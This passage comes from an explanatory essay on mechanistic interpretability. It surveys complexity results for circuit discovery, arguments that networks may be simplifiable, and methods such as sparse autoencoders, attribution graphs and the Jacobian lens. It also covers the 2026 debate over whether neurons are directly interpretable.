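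- **Sensitivity to the starting point.** Biologists model population sizes with the formula *x*ₙ₊₁ = *rx*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ). With *r* = 4, starting from 0.51 gives about 0.53 after ten steps, while starting from 0.52 gives about 0.996. In training, merely changing the range from which the initial weights are drawn has altered the error on new data by up to 12%.
- **Feedback.** Each adjustment to a weight depends on all the other weights, and changes the conditions for the next adjustment.
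- **Sensitivity to context.** In one experiment, a change to a single training image, too slight to see, flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity will remain. But their argument is about how a network got its weights, and an unpredictable history can have a simple result. They mention a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny push decides which way it rolls. Nobody can predict which side it will land on, but anyone can see where it is afterwards.

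### Small circuits that are hard to find

Even if a few neurons are responsible for some behaviour, researchers still have to find them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard this is for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. One of their basic questions is whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most *u* neurons for a given input.

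A network of 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons. Testing a billion sets per second would take about 40 trillion years. A method might not need to test them all, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast in every case would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Requiring the circuit to match the network on *every* input makes the problem harder still. The problem remains hard even for networks with few layers, or if the method only has to guarantee a circuit close in size to the smallest.

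Related problems are also hard. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves a similar result for circuits modelled on those in brains, using a class of problems believed to be even harder. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), it is NP-hard to find the fewest neurons that could do a given network's job, even with only two layers between input and output. So there is probably no quick general way to check whether a much smaller model could do the same job.

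Researchers can quickly find a less ambitious kind of circuit. A sufficient circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Researchers can put the neurons in any order and consider the first neuron, the first two, and so on. The empty set fails and the full set works, so at some point adding one neuron must turn a failure into a success. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. However, the resulting circuit may contain any number of neurons that do nothing useful.

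Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy example to show how misleading a test can be. Their network has two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*₁ | *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | *x*₁ |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| *v*₆ | always 0 |

The equal pairs cancel out, so the output is always *x*₂. The circuit made of *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ works, and it still works if *v*₂ and *v*₃ are removed together, leaving only *v*₁. But removing any one part breaks it, so a researcher who tested the parts one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three are needed.

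These proofs are about the worst case. They show that no efficient method is likely to work for every network, but the networks people train might be easier. Programs that solve other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and some of the circuit problems can be translated into a form those programs accept. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far counts against trained networks being especially easy. However, understanding a behaviour doesn't require the smallest possible circuit. A circuit with only a few spare neurons would do.

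### Reasons to expect irrelevant detail

James Woodward, whose account of explanation supplied the first premise, discusses this problem in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), his comments on a book by the philosopher Robert Batterman. Woodward writes of theories of the brain that "there had better be such irrelevant detail", because a theory that needed all the detail would be far too complicated. This gives us a reason to hope for irrelevant detail but no evidence that it exists, and Woodward allows that in some fields the search may be hopeless. But irrelevance also comes in degrees. The equations for flowing water contain a few numbers that depend on its molecules, such as its viscosity, but leave out almost everything else about them.

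Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers sceptics who say that faithful explanations must become useless as systems grow more complex. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, yet biologists "seem undaunted by their project". Potts is right that researchers have much better access to a network than to an animal, since they can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly. But access doesn't make a system simple, since anyone can inspect every entry in the coin-toss table. Biologists have made progress because living things turned out to be organised, so the question is whether there are reasons to expect networks to be organised too.

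#### Near-decomposability

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, gives one general reason why complex behaviour can have a short explanation. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Simon imagined a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. With ten rooms of ten cubicles, describing the building takes 100 temperatures at first. After a few hours, the temperatures within each room have evened out, and ten are enough. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it is affected only by the overall temperature of the others.

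Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why such systems should be common. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the watchmaker is interrupted. One builds each watch in a single run. If there is a 1% chance of interruption at each part, only about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds. The other builds stable units of ten parts and joins those in tens, so each unit succeeds about nine times in ten. Complex things are much more likely to be completed if they form from stable pieces.

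For neural networks this is only an analogy. Training adjusts all the weights together, so it doesn't assemble a network from finished pieces. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the connections between groups of neurons weak, either. Simon conceded that complex systems without this kind of structure might largely escape our understanding. The systems scientists have understood so far may therefore be an unrepresentative sample.

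#### Coarse-graining cellular automata

Goldenfeld, one of the two physicists behind the term "model chaos", later tested the idea of irreducibility directly. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single new cell, using a fixed table *P* to choose its colour. The attempt succeeded if the new row followed a rule of its own. If *A* is the original rule and *B* the new one, then for every starting row *x*:

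*P*(*A*ᴺ(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*))

Running the original rule for *N* steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step. This is conditional irrelevance applied to a system that changes over time. If two rows look the same after coarse-graining, they must continue to look the same.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Working through the possibilities shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only if all its cells are black. A block will then be black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring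 blocks are black now. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which is easy to predict because black regions shrink steadily from their edges. This description is exact, but it leaves out patterns smaller than a block.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including some of the most complex. They did not know whether the other 16 failed for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason. The search quickly gets harder as blocks grow, because even with two colours a block of N cells has 2 to the power 2ᴺ possible tables, which is 65,536 when N is four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ when N is seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven by abandoning each partly filled table as soon as it broke the condition. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, all with blocks of five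 or six. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that success becomes almost certain for large enough blocks.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the coarse-grainings reveal very little. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that the two physicists knew had been proved irreducible. One coarse-graining of it uses blocks of six cells and reduces 64 patterns to 63. Another uses blocks of twelve and reduces 4,096 patterns only to 2,965. A third produces a rule under which every cell turns white at once. It works only because one five-cell pattern can never appear after the start, and it shows nothing more about Rule 110 than that.

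Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, is a more encouraging case. Black cells are cars, and each car moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in blocks of two gives a new rule with three colours. The colours mostly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams, which are features a traffic engineer might have chosen anyway.

These results are also only suggestive for neural networks. A cellular automaton applies the same rule to every cell, while a network may have billions of different weights. Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules.

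#### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Another reason comes from models with many adjustable numbers. Suppose we start with one gram each of two radioactive substances that decay at rates *a* and *b* per hour. After an hour, the total amount left is e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ grams. If both rates are 1.1, the total is 0.666. Raising both rates to 1.2 reduces it to 0.602, but raising one to 1.2 and lowering the other to 1.0 barely changes it, to 0.669. The total depends heavily on the sum of the rates and hardly at all on their difference.

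The physicist James Sethna and colleagues call combinations like the sum "stiff" and those like the difference "sloppy". Moving a distance *δ* from the best fit along one of a model's natural combinations of parameters increases the error by about ½*λδ*², where *λ* measures that combination's stiffness. In 2007 Ryan Gutenkunst, Sethna and colleagues examined 17 models from systems biology and found that in all of them the values of *λ* were spread over many powers of ten, so a few combinations strongly affected the error and most barely affected it.

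This reason applies directly to trained networks, because a network is also a model with adjustable numbers. Levent Sagun and colleagues found that most values of *λ* in small trained networks were close to zero and only a few were large. But a stiff combination may involve every weight in the network, so finding one doesn't reveal how the network works. The error is also an average over many inputs, so a change that ruined the network's answer to one input in a million would barely affect it and would count as sloppy. The rare cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about could be hidden among the sloppy combinations.

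A network's activity, like its weights, can be compressible. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose activity can be summarised by six numbers. But this network was linear, meaning that its responses were proportional to its inputs, and its pattern of connections forced the activity to be simple. The example shows that a network can be much simpler than its number of neurons suggests, but not that training will make a network simple.

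#### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth bases an argument on the world that networks learn about. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away from it. Let *X* be the full state of the system, *Y* the state of something distant, and *f*(*X*) a summary much smaller than *X*. The condition is:

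*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Once we know the summary, the rest of the detail doesn't help us predict *Y*. To predict a planet's orbit, for example, we need its star's mass and position but not the arrangement of the star's atoms. This condition resembles conditional irrelevance, but it concerns what we can predict from information rather than what would happen if someone intervened.

Wentworth also expects many different kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, to settle on roughly the same summaries. Repeated rolls of a loaded die show why. Once we know how the die is loaded, earlier rolls don't help us predict later ones. Anyone can work out the loading from a large enough set of rolls, so two people who watched different rolls would reach the same conclusion.

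Unlike Simon's argument, this one yields a prediction that trained networks will contain features corresponding to these summaries. The prediction is still a hypothesis, and it could be true even if a network also relied on many other things, such as the facts about balloons that it has to store somewhere. A network also learns from its training data, which may be a poor guide to the world. For example, the classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies had found a good summary of its pictures but had learned very little about wolves.

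## How researchers look for features inside neural networks

General arguments can make it more plausible that a trained network has a few important features, but researchers still have to examine the network to find them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability first looked at single neurons. Most then turned to directions, each of which combines many neurons, and in 2026 some returned to neurons.

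### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) set out a programme for finding features, based on their work on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. They proposed that features are the basic units of a network, that weights join features into circuits whose computations people can follow, and that different networks form similar features and circuits.

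One of their circuits detects cars. Neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels feed into a single car neuron, and the weights make it respond more strongly to images with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. These connections explain why the neuron responds to cars.

Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several things that seem unrelated. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers looked for a hidden connection. If the neuron detected sleekness, for example, it should also have responded to snakes and ferrets, but in such tests it responded only to cats and cars.

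In the next layer, the car neuron connected to several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. The team concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

This was the original example of superposition, the idea that a network stores extra features as overlapping directions. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, while superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The paper studies networks small enough for researchers to work out exactly how superposition can happen.

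### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case is a layer of two numbers that has to represent three features, say "car", "dog" and "tree". Two directions at right angles would keep two features completely separate, but would leave no room for the third. The best compromise is to space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- car: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

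To store an image's features, the layer multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction and adds up the products. An image of a car alone gives (1, 0), so the reading for "car" is 1. But the readings for "dog" and "tree" are both −0.5, although neither is there. In general:

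reading for car = car − 0.5 × dog − 0.5 × tree

The unwanted −0.5 is called interference. It does no harm here if the later neurons set negative sums to zero, as is common, because the readings become 1, 0 and 0. Interference causes problems when two features are present at once.

| What the image contains | Readings for car, dog, tree | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A car | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
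| A car and a dog | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A car and a faint dog (strength 0.4) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When a car and a dog are both present, both readings fall by half. If the dog is faint, its reading disappears. When all three features are present at full strength, they cancel out and leave nothing in the layer.

Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three features appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 1% of the images with any of them have more than one. If each appears in half of all images, the figure is 57%.

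Larger layers have much more room for directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in a layer of 10,000 neurons typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the triangle's directions. Small overlaps can still add up, and 100 other active features would typically produce interference of about 0.1.

A network that stored features like this would be hard to read one neuron at a time. In the triangle, the first neuron has the value −0.5 for both a dog and a tree, so we can't tell from that value alone which one is present. The pairing is also arbitrary, because rotating all three directions together would store the features just as well but give every neuron a different mixture. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about how the network works from knowing which concepts share a neuron.

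### What counts as a feature

In the triangle, a feature is a direction, and most of the tools researchers have built since 2022 also treat features this way. The idea rests on two claims by Chris Olah: that a network represents two features together by adding their directions, and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) sets out both claims and then argues against them.

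Hewitt found exceptions to both in ordinary language models. One vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered well towards a different task, but their sum steered towards a third, unrelated one. These results show that researchers can't assume a direction will have the same meaning at every strength. But Hewitt trained the vectors to have such effects, so the results don't show that a network's own features usually behave this way.

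A rival definition treats a feature as a small space of several dimensions. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which no single direction can represent. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes a rabbit feature with the ears in one part of the space and the face in another. Someone who defined features as single directions would probably count this as several features and might miss how they fit together.

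The oldest definition treats each neuron as a feature. Its advantage is that researchers don't have to choose the features. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are real units of the calculation, unlike arbitrary directions. But if superposition is common, neurons are the wrong units for interpreting the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder does this in several steps:

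1. Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text or many images and record one layer's activations each time, as a vector *x*.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *f*₁ to *f*ₘ. It multiplies *x* by a set of weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero.
3. The second half, the decoder, has a direction *d* for every number on the list. It tries to rebuild the activations as *x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*, where *c* is a constant vector.
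4. A training program adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

   *L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₘ|)

5. Researchers look at the inputs that make each *f* large, propose a meaning for it and test the proposal by intervening.

The first part of the loss measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the numbers to zero, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The directions must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the numbers tiny and the directions long.

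The triangle example shows why a penalty can reveal hidden directions. An image of a dog has activations (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder whose directions matched the two neurons and their negatives would need amounts of 0.5 and 0.87 to rebuild this, a total of 1.37. With the triangle's directions, it would need only an amount of 1 in the "dog" direction. The smaller total means a lower penalty, so training favours the triangle's directions.

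But the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If λ is 0.2, rebuilding a car perfectly gives a penalty of 0.2 and no error. Rebuilding it at 0.9 of its strength gives a penalty of 0.18 and an error of 0.01, for a lower total of 0.19. The autoencoder may also merge features. If cars and dogs often appear together, a new direction for "car with dog" can rebuild the pair with an amount of 1, while separate directions need a total of 2. Some later versions limit how many numbers can be active instead of penalising their size, which removes the underestimation but still favours merging.

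In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its language models. But the features left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that if we replace one layer's activations in a language model with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. So the details the autoencoder left out were not conditionally irrelevant.

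### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on a method for tracing how features combine on a single prompt. The researchers first built a replacement model, which uses features like those of a sparse autoencoder in place of the original neurons. They trained these features to reproduce what the neurons compute from their inputs, rather than to rebuild the activations themselves. An attribution graph then shows which features are active on the prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each one contributes to the others and to the answer.

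In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that favour the answer "Austin". A weaker route also runs directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers tested the middle step by replacing the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the Texas features were causally relevant. They were also semantically relevant, because we can see why a model would need to represent Texas to answer the question.

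Defenders of relevant features hope for this kind of explanation, but the researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes.

The replacement model was also only approximate. Run on its own, it predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. To make each graph match the original model's behavior on a prompt, the researchers added back the difference between the two models at each step as an "error" item. These items can affect the answer, but nobody knows what they represent. The researchers also took as given how the model directs its attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. A graph could show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. Anthropic extended the method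 to attention in July 2025. That month it also published a toy example in which a replacement model learned to produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, which shows that matching outputs don't guarantee that a replacement works the same way as the original.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, identifies the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later. This is a more modest aim than listing every feature or tracing a whole computation. It fits a wider change at the company, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes as a move away from the goal of complete understanding.

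A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model uses the vector from the final layer to predict the next token, but the vectors from earlier layers are long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how the lens translates these lists into words. Let *h* be the vector at some middle layer and *h*′ the vector at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers measure how much a tiny change to each number in *h* changes each number in *h*′. If raising the third number in *h* by 0.01 raises the fifth number in *h*′ by 0.02, for instance, the ratio is 2. A table of all these ratios is called a Jacobian. They average the tables over many positions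 in a thousand pieces of text:

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

The lens then treats everything after the middle layer as if it simply multiplied *h* by *J*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W* is the model's own table that turns a final vector into a score for every token, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because a single text would not separate what the state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in that text.

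In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, "nine" at later ones and then "seven", though none of these words appeared in what the model wrote.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the vector and left the rest unchanged, the model said "Rugby".

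The researchers then compared the part of a concept's representation that the lens picks out with the rest of it. The lens's part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread. Swapping this part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same overall size, did so in only 5%. This is strong evidence that a small part of a network's state can control a particular behaviour.

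The lens's directions matter much less for some behaviours than for naming a concept the model is representing. According to Anthropic, a model that can't use them still writes fluent text and recalls simple facts, though it does worse at harder reasoning. The directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The standard lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and gives mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that filters out some of the noise. Even a perfect readout would show that the model had reached "nine" but not how it squared three.

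### The case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew that paper's best-known evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was a misreading, that most neurons can be understood as they are, and that researchers can therefore study a network without training a second one to untangle it. The essay received far more attention than work in this field usually does. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised the essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

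Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, re-examined the neuron that responds to cats and cars. The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports in *推翻一切！* (2026) that the neuron detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate it, while round shapes such as balls and wheels push it in the opposite direction.

Earlier researchers had relied partly on artificial images, which a program adjusts gradually until they activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in the artificial images whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's newer method produces artificial images that activate the network more like real photographs do.

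The V shape explains why flames and water jets activate the neuron, which "cats or cars" does not, and why round shapes have the opposite effect. This matters because it is easy to think of something that any two objects have in common, so an explanation that covered only cats and cars might have been invented to fit them. The earlier tests looked for a shared quality such as sleekness and apparently missed a shared outline.

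The car circuit has a similar explanation. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as a car seen from the front or a dog looking at the photographer. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers "car" from the combination, as one would have to if the network were storing the feature there. The car circuit was the only one of this kind that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other.

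#### Retraining the image classifier

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. In the retrained model, which is the same size and learned from the same data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

This result is strong evidence against superposition as an explanation of that layer. If a shortage of neurons had caused the confusion, a network with no more neurons should have been just as confusing. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds.

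Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut the layer containing the curve detectors from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, which would be unexpected if networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier neurons that each responded most strongly to a different angle.

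The triangle suggests caution about this test, because overlapping directions work badly for features that often occur together, and a single photograph may contain dozens of curves. The superposition hypothesis therefore doesn't clearly predict that a network would overlap its curve detectors. A language model is a better place to look for superposition because it deals with many things that almost never occur together, such as the plot of one novel and the side effects of one drug.

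#### How neurons grow

Cammarata proposes that most neurons that still look polysemantic result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new responses related to its old ones as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Leiphone's example from an image model, a neuron for rapeseed flowers came to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli.

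This idea is hard to refute by looking only at the trained network, because a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything to anything else. Cammarata's best evidence is that researchers can watch the steps happen during training. But knowing how the neuron acquired its responses doesn't always tell us what it means when it is active. Someone who sees the rapeseed neuron respond still has to find out whether the picture contains a flower, a dog or a vegetable. Other neurons active at the same time might show which it is, but then the meaning depends on a combination of neurons, as it does under superposition.

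#### Estimates for a language model

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The percentages are of "poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron, rather than of whole neurons, because many neurons in these models can take positive or negative values and may do a different job in each direction. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

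Results from 2023 were very different. Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of about 307,000 explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation.

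The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects differences in the models, the tools and the definition of success. The OpenAI test required an explanation to predict a neuron's activation across many inputs, including weak activations. Cammarata's estimate is based on whether a neuron has one main job, and Cammarata acknowledges that this depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The audit had also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

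### Further evidence, and the replies

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero. This raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

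The researchers then had AI agents describe neurons in plain language and tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a second AI model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random passages are unrelated to what the neuron does. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activations that the second model guessed from the description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage from switching it off that such a substitution could have repaired.

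Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a different reason why neurons had looked confusing. Earlier work mostly described the inputs that activate a neuron and paid less attention to what the neuron then adds to the model's answer. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it seems polysemantic only if we look at its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

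This is good evidence against the idea that language models pack concepts into neurons at random, but it is less clear how much it helps anyone understand a whole model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts, who had earlier defended interpretability research against its sceptics, said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not greatly change the overall situation.

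It was fairer to call the essay a hunch in October than after the November studies, which tested many of its claims directly. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. The figures of 0.01% and 90% probably measure different things, which would explain why they seem impossible to reconcile. Someone can know the main function of 90% of a network's neurons and still be able to explain only a tiny share of what the network does with them.

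inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, put numbers on part of this problem. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

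### What legible neurons would show

If most neurons are legible, researchers can study the network's own parts and avoid the errors introduced by replacing them. Many of those parts would also be semantically relevant, and learning which concepts share a neuron would be informative. These benefits would support the view that a network can be understood through its features.

Neuron descriptions wouldn't make the network small enough to understand. Every condition in Søgaard's huge decision tree is also legible, but the tree is still too large to understand. A person reading one description per second would need more than three days to read about the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token. That person would then know what each neuron does, but not how the neurons together produce the next word.

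A short explanation would be possible if the neurons worked in groups that people could describe as units. Shone and Dunlap found some support for this. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. Perhaps a few words could describe what such a group does, as they do for a family of curve detectors. The groups would then be the relevant features, and researchers would have to show that the details inside each group are conditionally irrelevant. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

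The neurons that nobody understands could also matter out of proportion to their number. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers took up this work partly to discover harmful behaviour before it occurs. A neuron that is active only in rare circumstances could cause such behaviour.

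The closest equivalent in a language model to rebuilding the curve circuit by hand is the test that replaced single neurons with descriptions. Replacing 100,000 neurons at once would come much closer to testing whether anyone understands the whole model, because errors in the descriptions might then cancel out or build up from layer to layer.

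## Whether the features found are the system's own

Suppose two research teams found different sets of features that predicted a network's behaviour equally well. If nothing showed which set the network uses, it would be hard to say that either team understood the network.

Different accounts don't always conflict. One team might treat a family of curve detectors as a single unit while the other describes each detector, and both could be right. But if one team claims that a network sums three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, and the other claims that it adds the last two and then the first, their accounts conflict. Both procedures give the same total for any three numbers, so inputs and outputs alone can't show which one the network follows, and the evidence has to come from inside the network.

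### A chip that people already understood

Evidence from inside a system can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. The chip's design was known, so they could check their results against it. They simulated every transistor (a tiny switch) while the chip ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

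Neuroscientists often study part of a brain by damaging it and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip, disabling its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checking whether each of the three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

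The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, which are not specific to any game. So a transistor is not a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because disabling it stops only *Donkey Kong*. The 385 transistors were causally relevant to particular games, but we would have learned almost nothing about how the chip works from a list of them. Jonas and Kording also found patterns in the chip's activity with other methods, but these did not reveal how its parts were organised.

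The experiment casts less doubt on research that starts with a hypothesis. An engineer who suspected that certain transistors stored the result of an addition could change the stored result and see whether the rest of the chip used the new number. Researchers can test neural networks in the same way.

### Swapping an intermediate result

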